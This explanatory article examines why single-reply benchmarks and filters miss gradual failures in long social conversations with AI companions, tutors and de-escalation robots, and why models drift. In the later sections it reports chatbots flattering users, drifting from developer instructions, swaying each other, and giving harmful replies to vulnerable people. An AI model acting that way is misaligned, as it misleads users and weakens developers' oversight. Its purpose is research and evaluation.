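# Testing guardrails in long social conversations: goals that are subjective, relational and judged afterwards

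## What makes the success of a social conversation hard to define?

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse with people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. Most now run on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue any passage it is given. People often use these systems for practical tasks such as finding a fact, fixing code or booking a table, but developers also build them for social purposes, such as keeping an older person company, coaching someone in a skill, or calming a child who is too upset to stay in class. There is demand for such social uses. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 66% of respondents were willing to use generative AI for things like personal advice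 and relationship counselling.

Keeping a conversational system within limits requires being able to tell a good conversation from a bad one. That is easy when the system is booking a restaurant, but not when it is keeping someone company for an hour. The difficulty comes partly from how these systems work and partly from the nature of companionship.

### How a chat model builds a reply

A conversation consists of turns, each a message from one party. When a person sends a message, the software around the model puts together a single text, and the model extends it piece by piece, each new piece depending on what came before. *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025), a study that put a language model into a companion robot, describes what this text usually contains. It starts with a description of how the system should behave, which developers call the system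 prompt, followed by the last few turns of the dialogue. In OpenAI's interface for developers, instructions at the system prompt's level take precedence over anything the user writes, and messages labelled as the assistant's count as the model's own earlier replies.

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI's documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the software has to include the earlier messages every time. Newer services add them automatically, but the model still receives the history as input and OpenAI still charges for it.

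The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, including its reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is about 2,500 pages by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. An afternoon's chat fits easily, but months of daily conversation may not, in which case the software can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

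One consequence matters for everything that follows: the model's replies become part of the material from which it builds its next ones. Ramnauth and colleagues borrow notation from robotics to describe this. At step $t$ the conversation is in a state $s_t$, which covers the dialogue so far and anything else that bears on what happens next. The model takes an action $a_t$, in most cases a reply. The next state is then

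$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ stands for whatever the system does not control, chiefly what the person says next. The whole sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ is the trajectory. On this description a reply can be harmless when you look at it alone and still lead to a state from which the conversation goes badly.

### Guardrails and benchmarks

A guardrail is a mechanism meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within set limits. Ramnauth and colleagues sort guardrails by where they act. The earliest act during training, when developers adjust the model towards replies that human raters prefer, or have it criticise and revise its own drafts against a written list of principles. Developers can also put instructions in the system prompt, such as telling the model to avoid medical advice, which is easy but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Some methods restrict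 which words the model can pick as it writes, which controls form well but meaning poorly. Separate filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, sort messages into categories like hate speech or self-harm and block or flag harmful ones. Frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let a developer combine several checks and script the permitted paths of a conversation. If a model can also take actions, such as writing to a database or moving a robot, further checks inspect each planned action before it happens.

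Companies usually combine several of these. Ramnauth and colleagues are concerned that most of them work on one message at a time. Training changes what a model does on average but enforces nothing during a conversation, and a filter classifies the message it receives, usually without regard to where the conversation is heading.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which developers score many models and rank them, often on a public leaderboard. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe that most benchmarks for generative AI consist of independent pairs of one query and one response. They distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, which benchmarks measure, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences once people use the system. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is arguably that they leave out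 how people interpret the output and what people then do with it. This omission matters little for a quiz question, but it leaves out most of what makes a conversation for companionship successful.

### Subjective, relational, retrospective

The central claim of Ramnauth and colleagues is that people judge many social goals "subjectively, relationally, and retrospectively", and that current benchmarks capture such goals poorly.

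Success is easier to define when a task has a checkable answer, as in a test of an elderly-care robot. Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, gave their robot five permitted actions: follow the person, go to a named room, fetch an item, alert staff, or stop. They tested it with nine spoken instructions, ten times each, in a simulated care facility. A trial counted as a success if the robot chose the right action and carried it out, so anyone with a list of the right actions could have marked the results. The robot succeeded in 84 of the 90 trials, including nine of the ten in which it was told "I feel dizzy" and was supposed to alert a nurse.

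One of the nine instructions, though, was "Can you stay with me for a while?" The right action was to follow, and the robot scored ten out of ten. This is a fair test of whether the robot understands a request to come along, but it doesn't measure whether a lonely person would have felt any less alone. Liu and colleagues separately collected opinions on things like naturalness and trust, using five-point scales, but only from ten people aged 20 to 30, who were all much younger than a typical care-home resident.

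The three adverbs that Ramnauth and colleagues use each name a different difficulty, and each difficulty can occur without the other two. The paper lists the adverbs together in one sentence and moves on to examples without distinguishing them.

A goal is *subjective* when the person's own experience determines whether it has been met. Bath water is at the right temperature if it feels right to the bather, whatever the thermometer reads. Another bather may disagree without either of them being wrong. Each bather can tell immediately, and nobody else is involved.

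A goal is *relational* when success depends on the fit between two parties. For example, two people carrying a table keep it level only if they lift to the same height, so you can't tell whether one is lifting to the correct height without knowing how high the other is lifting. A spirit level on the table would show the result immediately, so a goal can be relational without being subjective or judged afterwards.

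A goal is *retrospective* when it can only be judged afterwards, because later events determine the value of earlier ones. For example, if a forecaster predicts on Monday that it will rain on Friday, nobody can tell whether the forecast is right until Friday. Then anyone can check it with a rain gauge, regardless of how they feel about the weather or the forecaster.

The distinction matters for testing because the remedies differ. Asking the participant addresses subjectivity but not timing, because someone asked after the second message has little more idea than anyone else how the conversation will turn out. Waiting until the end addresses timing, but a stranger who then reads the transcript still has to guess what the participant felt. Neither remedy makes it possible to grade the model's half of the conversation against a fixed list of good replies.

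### A conversation that fails politely

*More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) opens with a scene that shows all three properties, and the same researchers use it again in 2026. A robot in a care home dispenses medication and manages routine health tasks. Alex, a resident, says hello and asks how it's going. The robot greets him and asks how it may help. Alex explains that he is just making conversation and asks whether anything interesting has happened in its world. The robot replies that it has access to a vast database of news articles and asks whether he would like information on a specific topic. Alex tells it never mind, says the weather will be nice this weekend, and asks how the robot would spend it. The robot gives him the forecast, with daytime highs around 75°F and comfortable evening lows of 60°F.

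None of these replies is false or rude, so a fact-checker and a filter for harmful content would pass them all. A strict marker might object to the last one, since Alex asked how the robot would spend the weekend and it replied with temperatures. But the opening offer of help is standard at a service desk, and a test of that reply alone would pass it.

Ramnauth and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing four motives for a conversational reply. A reply can inform, as a forecast does, or assist ("How can I help?"). It can also express a feeling or an opinion, or draw the other person out, for instance by asking what they will do with their time off. Alex's robot only informs and assists. In the 2024 paper, they define small talk as informal, light-hearted conversation that serves to build or sustain a connection and conveys little of substance, so better information would not have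 made the exchange succeed. In the 2026 paper, they attribute the robot's habit to developers building language models to be comprehensive and useful for tasks.

The same forecast, word for word, would be a successful reply to a resident who is wondering whether to bring a coat. It failed with Alex because he wanted something else, and because each of his openings met the wrong kind of reply. The first offer of help looks like the start of a pattern only after two more like it have followed.

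The scene is invented, so it is not evidence of how often real robots behave this way. Irfan and colleagues provide some evidence from a study in which 34 Swedish-speaking older adults talked one to one with a companion robot. They found the robot's replies repetitive, superficial and disengaging. There were also frequent interruptions, slow answers and made-up facts, and the conversations left people frustrated, confused or worried. The robot ran GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and some of the trouble came from speech recognition and turn-taking, which are unrelated to the purpose of a reply. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would get on with Alex, but it does show that real older people have encountered the shallowness depicted in the scene.

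Ramnauth and colleagues grant that small talk has no single correct reply and no clear point of failure, but they point out that people readily notice when a partner lectures, gives unwanted advice or lets the conversation hit a dead end. Small talk is easier to define by what it excludes, namely tasks, dense information, persuasion and emotional intimacy. Testers can therefore measure length, detail and uninvited help in a transcript, although even together these measurements can't establish that a chat was pleasant.

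### Which goals share the properties

The success of companionship is fully subjective, relational and judged afterwards, and there is little else to measure it by. This is only partly true of tutoring, because an examiner can also check a result, such as whether the pupil can do long division a week later. Whether the pupil feels like carrying on is still subjective. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that tells a pupil an answer is incorrect and to try again. This is ordinary feedback the first time, but after several blunt corrections in a row it may be discouraging, and a gentler sentence would work better. The right wording therefore depends on the recent history.

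Practice for therapy is similar to tutoring. The same researchers built a robot that helps adults with autism rehearse small talk at home, in short conversations with feedback after each. An assessor could observe some of the skills, such as starting a conversation or ending one respectfully. But the researchers were mainly concerned with psychological safety and with keeping the robot in its role as a training partner, rather than letting it become a friend or an unqualified counsellor. Success sometimes meant saying nothing, so the robot skipped the session if the sensors detected several people in the room talking to each other.

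De-escalation, which means helping someone in a state of anger or panic return to calm, differs most from companionship. For a public school, Ramnauth and colleagues designed a robot that leads upset children through breathing exercises, drawing and other short activities. They wanted children to recover faster and spend less time away from class, and the time away can be measured directly. The goal is still as relational as in any other social conversation, because an open-ended question may suit a calm child but unsettle one who is fixated on a topic or refusing to engage. A measure suited to companionship, such as how long a child happily chats with the robot, would be misleading here because the child misses class during that time.

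### Limits that a single reply can break

Social goals also come with ordinary limits that can be checked. A companion that encourages self-harm has failed, even if the conversation was pleasant until then. Ramnauth and colleagues' system gives each rule a setting for how strictly to enforce it, with almost no tolerance for harmful content and some leeway for style. A single-turn test, which sends one prompt and scores one reply, suits the strict rules because one bad reply is enough to prove the fault.

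Some dangers to a distressed person are harder to catch. Ramnauth and colleagues imagine a user who tells a support system that nobody would care if they disappeared. The system says it is sorry and suggests getting some rest and coming back to things tomorrow. They argue that a check on that reply alone might pass it, even as the conversation moves towards a point where help is much harder to give. This may not be their best example, because talk of disappearing is itself a warning sign, and a test written by clinicians could fail the reply immediately. Elsewhere in the paper they mention a harder case, in which the signs of risk build up over several turns and a model instructed to recommend professional help does not do so consistently.

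## What does a gradual loss of coherence look like?

Conversations also deteriorate in less dangerous ways. Over ten minutes, a chat about someone's weekend can turn into long answers that have less and less to do with the weekend. Ramnauth and colleagues measured this decline in their 2024 paper on small talk, and they rely on the result in their 2026 argument for guardrails that follow a whole conversation. They did find a decline, but it was slight, and a much larger failure was present from the start.

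### Two kinds of coherence

Speech is coherent when its statements connect with one another and with a shared topic. *Going off the rails*, a study of speech in people with brain damage, describes the distinction researchers often draw between local and global coherence. Local coherence is how closely neighbouring utterances relate in meaning, and global coherence is how closely each utterance relates to the overall topic.

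Suppose a woman mentions her tomatoes, her neighbour complains about slugs, she remembers eating snails in Paris, and he says his passport has expired. Each remark follows from the one before, so local coherence is high, but global coherence is low because the conversation has no single topic. The sociologist Harvey Sacks called this gradual shift between topics stepwise movement. *The effects of fake reviews during stepwise topic movement on shopping attitude* recounts that he contrasted it with boundary movement, in which speakers close one topic before opening the next. How much global coherence a conversation needs depends on its purpose. Neighbours can wander between topics without minding, but a tutor who drifted from fractions to passports would no longer be teaching the lesson.

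A reply can also stay on topic without serving the conversation's purpose, as the care-home robot's weather forecast did. To be coherent in a social conversation, a reply therefore has to fit the conversation's purpose as well as its topic and earlier content. Ramnauth and colleagues dealt with purpose by rating the motives of each message (informing, assisting, expressing something, drawing the other person out) separately from its coherence. They scored each motive instead of giving the message a single label, because a message can have several motives at once.

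### The norms of small talk

Linguists call talk of this kind phatic, a term that goes back to a 1923 essay by the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. Ramnauth and colleagues drew four norms from the research on it. Messages are brief. They are pleasant in tone, avoiding complaints and contentious subjects. They are non-specific, keeping to broad subjects that anyone can discuss. They are also thematically coherent, so the talk stays with related themes.

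If someone asks about your weekend, "Lovely, we finally got some sun" satisfies all four norms. Giving the hours of sunshine recorded at the nearest weather station would keep to the theme but break those of brevity and non-specificity.

Small talk norms vary by culture. *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) notes that Germans often take "How are you?" as a literal question, and that some Chinese professionals working in Australia may be unfamiliar with the role small talk plays there. A score for small talk therefore measures fit with one culture's habits, in this case largely American ones.

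### The first small-talk study

Ramnauth and colleagues had three volunteers chat by text with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Each model had the same one-sentence system prompt, which told it to be a friendly companion making casual small talk. Over 15 days, the volunteers talked to the models in random order, without knowing which one they were talking to, and kept each conversation going for at least ten turns. This produced 150 conversations containing 1,547 messages, or about ten per conversation counting both sides.

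Two research assistants, who were not told whether a person or a model had written a message, rated the messages from 1 to 5 on wordiness, tone, specificity and coherence, and also on the four motives. To see how far the assistants agreed, the researchers compared their ratings on 20 randomly chosen conversations using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The raters agreed most about brevity, with a kappa of 0.81, followed by tone (0.78) and specificity (0.74). They agreed least about coherence, at 0.65, though still far more than chance would produce. Agreement on the motives, which the researchers measured with a different statistic, ran from 0.86 to 0.93.

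The researchers then asked two things: how the models' messages differed from the people's on average, and whether the models' messages changed as a conversation went on. For the second question they fitted a straight line to the ratings, in effect

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta i + u_j + v_{m} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the rating of response number $i$ in conversation $j$. The terms $u_j$ and $v_m$ allow some conversations and some models to score higher or lower throughout, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The slope $\beta$ is the average change from one response to the next.

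| Rating | Models' mean | People's mean | Models' change per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness (1–5) | 4.55 | 1.23 | +0.10 |
| Tone (1–5, higher is more positive) | 3.02 | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 4.54 | 1.66 | +0.11 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 1.88 | 4.56 | −0.10 |
| Informative motive (0–1) | 0.37 | 0.01 | +0.18 |
| Assistive motive (0–1) | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.005 |
| Expressive motive (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
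| Person-directed motive (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.03 |

Only tone was nearly the same on both sides, and it did not change, so a filter for rudeness would have flagged nothing. Both averages were at the neutral midpoint, so the volunteers were not following the norm of pleasantness very closely either. The two sides differed widely on everything else. The volunteers wrote short, general messages that expressed or asked something, while the models wrote long, detailed ones that informed and offered help, which the volunteers almost never did.

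The informative slope of 0.18 per step seems too large, because the researchers rescaled the motives to run from 0 to 1 and nine such steps add up to 1.62. The slope probably refers to the original five-point ratings. If so, the motive slopes show the direction of change but can't be compared with the averages in the same rows.

### How the conversations went wrong

After each conversation the volunteers could comment freely, and from these comments Ramnauth and colleagues drew four kinds of failure.

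In a *dead end*, the model's message leaves nothing to respond to. One model invited further questions, wished the volunteer a fantastic weekend and hoped the hike would be enjoyable. The message was pleasant but read like the end of a customer-service call, and the volunteer did not know how to go on "in a way that doesn't feel forced".

*Unfocused* messages raise too many topics at once. A volunteer who was learning the piano received four questions in one message: what had prompted the decision, whether a particular moment had inspired it, what had been difficult and which piece was a favourite. Each question would have been fine alone, but together they made the conversation hard to follow because the volunteer had to choose which one to answer and drop the rest. A dead end has too little of the person-directed motive and the piano message has too much, so neither a high nor a low person-directed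 score guarantees a good reply.

*Emotional loops* arose in the few conversations that touched on something mildly negative. When a volunteer mentioned being busy, the model sympathised and asked what was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt led "down a rabbit hole", with every feeling amplified and no way back to lighter subjects. Of the four failures, this one depends most on earlier turns, because a single sympathetic question is ordinary kindness and the loop forms only when the model keeps asking more.

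The fourth failure is *unbalanced dialogue*, in which the model lectures. When a volunteer gave an opinion about phones, the model explained how having friends with iPhones can make switching easier, and the volunteer felt "reprimanded for conveying an opinion". The model's message was not hostile, but a detailed correction puts the speaker in the position of needing to be corrected.

More recent work suggests that emotional history does affect later replies. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people who revealed more or less about themselves in a planned order, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. They then compared replies to equally personal messages after different histories. The replies differed, especially in whether the replying model accepted or challenged the user's framing. The differences depended on how much deep disclosure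 had accumulated rather than on any single confession. They shrank when the simulated person returned to shallow talk, but most were still detectable after four shallow turns.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of real support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from the humans when the user stepped back from disclosure, rather than when the user opened up. That fits the volunteer's complaint, since the volunteer was stepping back when they wanted to move on. It isn't direct evidence of loops, though, because the study measured behaviours like flattery and companionship, not whether the model kept returning to the painful subject. Emotional support is also a different activity from small talk.

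### A slope too shallow to see in one reply

The fall in coherence is 0.10 of a point per response. Between the first response and the tenth there are nine steps, so the total fall is

$$9 \times 0.10 = 0.9$$

of a point on a five-point scale, which is noticeable. But the ratings of the models' messages had a standard deviation of 1.23, meaning that they typically lay more than a point away from their average. One step is about a twelfth of that spread.

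Suppose the ratings are independent and normally distributed, though normality is only a rough approximation on a five-point scale. The later of two consecutive responses picked at random then has about a 52% chance of being the less coherent one. Even the tenth response is less coherent than the first only about 70% of the time. The trend is therefore hard to see in any particular pair of messages, although it shows up reliably in averages over many conversations.

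The fall within a conversation may also have been smaller than 0.9. The volunteer wrote about half of the ten messages, judging by a later trial of the researchers' own guardrail under the same protocol, in which the model wrote 250 of 499. The paper doesn't make clear whether the message count used for the slope includes the volunteer's messages. If it does, the model's first and last replies are about eight steps apart and the fall is 0.8. If it includes only the model's replies, they are four steps apart and the fall is 0.4.

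### How much of the failure was gradual?

In 2026, Ramnauth and colleagues wrote that individual turns in small talk may look acceptable while "subtle norm violations accumulate across time". Their data only partly support this. If the coherence line passes through the models' average of 1.88 halfway through a ten-response conversation, it starts at about 2.3 and ends at about 1.4. The volunteers averaged 4.56. On that estimate, the models were more than two points behind at the first response, and the drift added less than one. Wordiness was also high from the start, rising from about 4.1 to the top of the scale. The raters marked down most of the individual replies.

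The 2026 paper also describes models drifting towards information and assistance. The drift towards information has support, but the claim about assistance rests on a slope of 0.005 per response, or less than a twentieth of a point over the whole conversation. The models offered help far too readily, but they did so about as much in the first message as in the last.

An average as low as 1.88 is a little surprising, because even the models of 2023 could usually stay on the subject. Length may partly explain it. A strict rater could mark down a message with four questions about the piano as incoherent because it touches on several themes. If so, the coherence and wordiness ratings partly measure the same fault. The raters also probably did not stay blind in practice, since one side's messages were rated 1.23 for wordiness and the other's 4.55.

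Three volunteers produced all 150 conversations, and the researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between conversations and between chatbots but not between volunteers. The data therefore give a precise estimate of how these three people got on with these three chatbots, but not of how people in general would.

There is also no slope for the volunteers' own messages, which would be a useful comparison because people drift off topic too. In *Similar neural networks respond to coherence during comprehension and production of discourse*, participants spoke for 50 seconds on a set topic, and the researchers divided the speech into ten five-second segments. Later segments were less related to the topic, with a correlation of −0.9. The participants had not run out of things to say, since they produced as many words at the end as at the beginning. They were speaking without a partner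 who could bring them back to the topic, but the result still shows that a decline in coherence is not by itself a sign of a defective speaker.

Steady coherence isn't necessarily ideal either. *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment*, a 2026 study of human pairs, tracked how similar the partners' words were in meaning as they talked. Pink noise, a pattern between randomness and rigid order that mixes slow swings with quick small ones, predicted how much people enjoyed the conversation. This suggests that part of what matters is how a conversation leaves a theme and returns to it, which an average coherence score doesn't measure.

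### Have newer models improved?

The three chatbots in the 2024 study are no longer current. Newer work has measured parts of the problem, but none of the studies below tracks coherence from reply to reply in casual text chat with a current model. One reason may be that small talk is a tiny part of general chatbot use. In *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), phatic messages made up 23 of 1,000 sampled prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023, and 16 of 1,000 in 2025. People choose which conversations to share, so the true proportion could be different, but a developer looking at such figures would be unlikely to prioritize small talk.

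The best data are on wordiness, which persists in recent models. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent 76 models 304 prompts that need only a short answer, and counted how many characters each reply ran beyond the shortest sufficient one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family as the most concise chatbot in the small-talk study, was the tersest. On a group of prompts that mixed bare acknowledgements such as "thanks" and "cool" with vague or meaningless input, it typically overran by 18 characters, while GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, overran by 190. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Each prompt was sent on its own, without a system prompt, so the test did not measure whether replies grow longer as a chat proceeds.

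Comparisons with human dialogue support this. According to *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, models imitating telephone calls wrote much longer turns than real callers in almost every phase of the call. *MT-PingEval* (2026) used a timed cooperative puzzle in which each side held information the other lacked. Such a task rewards brevity in a way that chatting doesn't. Yet people averaging only 10.6 words per turn produced dialogues that scored 0.86 on a measure of local coherence, higher than those of every model but one.

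Some models can now pass as casual company, at least in short conversations. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. GPT-4.5, prompted with a description of a humanlike persona, was taken for the human 73% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o without such a prompt was 21%, slightly lower than for ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s. A good prompt can thus achieve much more than the single sentence in the small-talk study would suggest, at least for five minutes. Pineda and colleagues used GPT-4o to make an industrial robot arm chat with people while it handed them pipes to assemble. All 29 people who worked with the chatty version answered its small talk, and they reported more rapport with it than others did with a version that spoke only about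 the task. These conversations also came in short bursts, so there was little time for coherence to decline.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) followed a longer conversation and included the human comparison that the small-talk study lacks. The researchers took a scripted negotiation exercise with 23 exchanges and had a fine-tuned Llama 3 write an alternative to each of the character's lines. Thirty-eight people rated both versions, each covering about half of the exchanges. As the dialogue went on, ratings of the human-written lines rose slightly while ratings of the model's lines fell. The gap in overall quality widened by 0.029 of a point per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 of a point from the first exchange to the last. The script somewhat favours the human lines, because its writers composed the other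 speaker's part to go with them.

The differences between individual replies were far larger than this trend. When people chose between the model's line and the scriptwriters' line, 5% preferred the model's at turn 12 and 68% preferred it at turn 19. Their preferences showed no significant trend over the conversation. Someone who tested only turn 19 would have concluded that the model was better than the scriptwriters.

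Voice models can fail much more dramatically. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In one example, the model introduces itself normally at first. At six minutes it is repeating a phrase about going back to your normal life, by nine minutes it has gone silent, and at thirteen it is talking gibberish.

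The researchers also ran sessions of up to 20 minutes on everyday subjects such as hobbies and family, with a language model as the other speaker. A model judge scored each minute from 1 to 5 on whether the speech made sense and, separately, on whether it suited what the partner had just said. Two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, fell to the lowest score on both within about ten minutes, partly because silence automatically scored 1. Unlike the shallow decline in text chat, this collapse would be obvious to anyone who started listening at minute thirteen. Kim and colleagues largely prevented it, without retraining the two models, by changing how they handle their recent history and how readily they repeat words. Both scores then held steady for the full session.

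## Why do models drift, and do they always?

Drift can mean that a model stops following an instruction from its developer, such as to answer in French, or that it moves away from the general character its training gave it, which no instruction in the conversation describes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for drift, and one that explains the first kind may not explain the second.

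### Attention to the system prompt

The best-known explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text. Each time the model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked the share of this weight that goes to the system prompt,

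$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model produces the next token after position $t$, and $|s|$ is the length of the system prompt in tokens. If the model spread its weight evenly, this share would be $|s|/t$. A 100-token prompt would have a tenth of the weight after 1,000 tokens and a twentieth after 2,000, regardless of who wrote them. In the model they examined, though, the share stayed nearly level within each reply and dropped sharply between one turn and the next.

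To measure drift, the researchers had two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. They then went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's message with a test question, and had a small program score whether the model's new reply still followed its system prompt. If the prompt required replies in French, the score was the program's confidence that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell as the rounds went on.

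Attention to the prompt fell and so did compliance, but Li and colleagues wrote that this shows "merely the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". They also measured the two in different models, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for attention and a 70-billion-parameter version for compliance.

They then intervened, replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1 and scaling down the other weights to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. Compliance improved, but the model lost some accuracy on exam questions. This is causal evidence that attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it, but it doesn't establish that the natural decline in attention caused the drift. More attention could improve compliance even if the drift had another cause.

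Llama 2 dates from 2023, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which compliance also fell as conversations got longer, across several kinds of model. The paper still describes the role of attention as a hypothesis.

### Earlier replies as examples

A chat model builds each reply partly from its earlier ones, so those replies may serve as examples. If the last six were lectures, the model has six examples of lecturing in its context. This would explain why a bad habit persists, but not why it starts.

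Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, looked for this pattern in 207,443 chatbot messages from real conversations with 19 people whom chatbot use had harmed. A chatbot's next reply was more likely to be undesirable when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 means no effect). An undesirable user message just before the reply also raised the odds, by a factor of 2.7. Conversation length made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.04.

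The result for length is the most useful of the three because it counts against the idea that chatbots get worse just because a conversation is long. The result for earlier content is only correlational. A conversation about a delusion could contain bad replies at the start and at the end without any reply influencing another. Johnson and Huo argue that the relative strength of the three predictors rules out topic as the sole explanation, but a topic that lasts for the whole conversation could produce much the same numbers. Testing whether the history itself changes a model's behaviour requires changing the history and keeping everything else the same.

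### What a long coding session does to 23 models

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment using a real session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The programmer had sent 1,242 messages and the assistant had taken 9,643 steps. At 12 points in the session, they copied the preceding stretch of transcript and gave it to each of 23 models, from ten organisations, as the model's own history. They then asked the model to set the code aside and answer an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded the copy after each answer so that no question could affect the next.

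A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. Saying "I don't have preferences" scored 3, and warmly recommending Python scored 0. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift gap is the difference between the average scores,

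$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}},$$

so a positive gap means that the real session moved the model away from the assistant's manner. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The table gives a selection, using the five questions closest to coding.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
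| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift, but probably for different reasons. Llama kept to the assistant's manner in both conditions. Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler, so its score had little room to fall. The small model Command R7B became slightly more assistant-like. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted which models would drift. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, larger than any in the original group, while GPT-6 had almost none.

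The history caused the gap, because nothing else differed between the two conditions, but it is less clear which part of the history was responsible. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the events of this particular session can't have mattered much. Because Claude had written the assistant's side, most of the other models were picking up another model's manner from messages labelled as theirs. That fits the idea that earlier replies serve as examples. But a real session also contains a programmer's messages and software output, and the comparison with filler doesn't separate their effects from those of the replies.

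When a session outgrows the context window, coding tools replace the older part with a summary. Ding and colleagues checked whether this reduced the gap, using 169 such replacements from a larger collection of 57 sessions. The gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the margin they had set in advance as amounting to no change. The shuffling result suggests that almost any real coding material may be enough to shift the model's manner, in which case a summary of coding work probably is too. There was also no accumulated drift for a summary to remove, because the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly after that.

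The size of these gaps depends heavily on the judge. In the larger collection, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.165. Judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero, but agreed on which models drifted more. For the original session, counting features such as hedging phrases, without a judge, showed the same broad shift.

Coding sessions differ from social conversations because the programmer wants working software and has little reason to confide in the assistant. The scoring doesn't suit social conversations either, because it treats having a favourite as a fault. A robot that said it would spend the weekend walking by the river would have been better company for Alex, the care-home resident, but that answer would have scored close to 0.

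### Following the user

Models may also drift because they adapt to the person they are talking to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) notes that researchers generally trace sycophancy to training on human ratings, and cites work in which the resulting errors compounded over several turns.

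Li and colleagues' experiment shows, on a small scale, how far this adaptation can go. The simulated user had its own system prompt, for instance to respond with lots of joy, which the tested model never received. Over the eight rounds, the tested model still began to behave as if it had the same instruction. The instruction could only have reached it through the simulated user's messages, so this is fairly good evidence of influence, though on style more than on opinion.

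Ko and Geiping's own experiment tested influence more directly. They had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how far a model's last reply had moved towards where its partner usually ended up. Paired models moved towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners strongly while moving little itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily shifted. Because the researchers chose the pairings, the experiment shows that models influence each other causally, but it doesn't show how easily a person would be swayed.

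If the person does change, the two sides may reinforce each other. Suppose each message has $r$ times the enthusiasm of the one before. After $n$ messages, the enthusiasm has changed by a factor of $r^n$. With $r = 1.05$ it is 2.7 times as strong after 20 messages, and with $r = 0.95$ it has faded to about a third. A slight tendency to exaggerate is therefore enough to make an ordinary exchange escalate, even though no message would look extreme next to the one before it.

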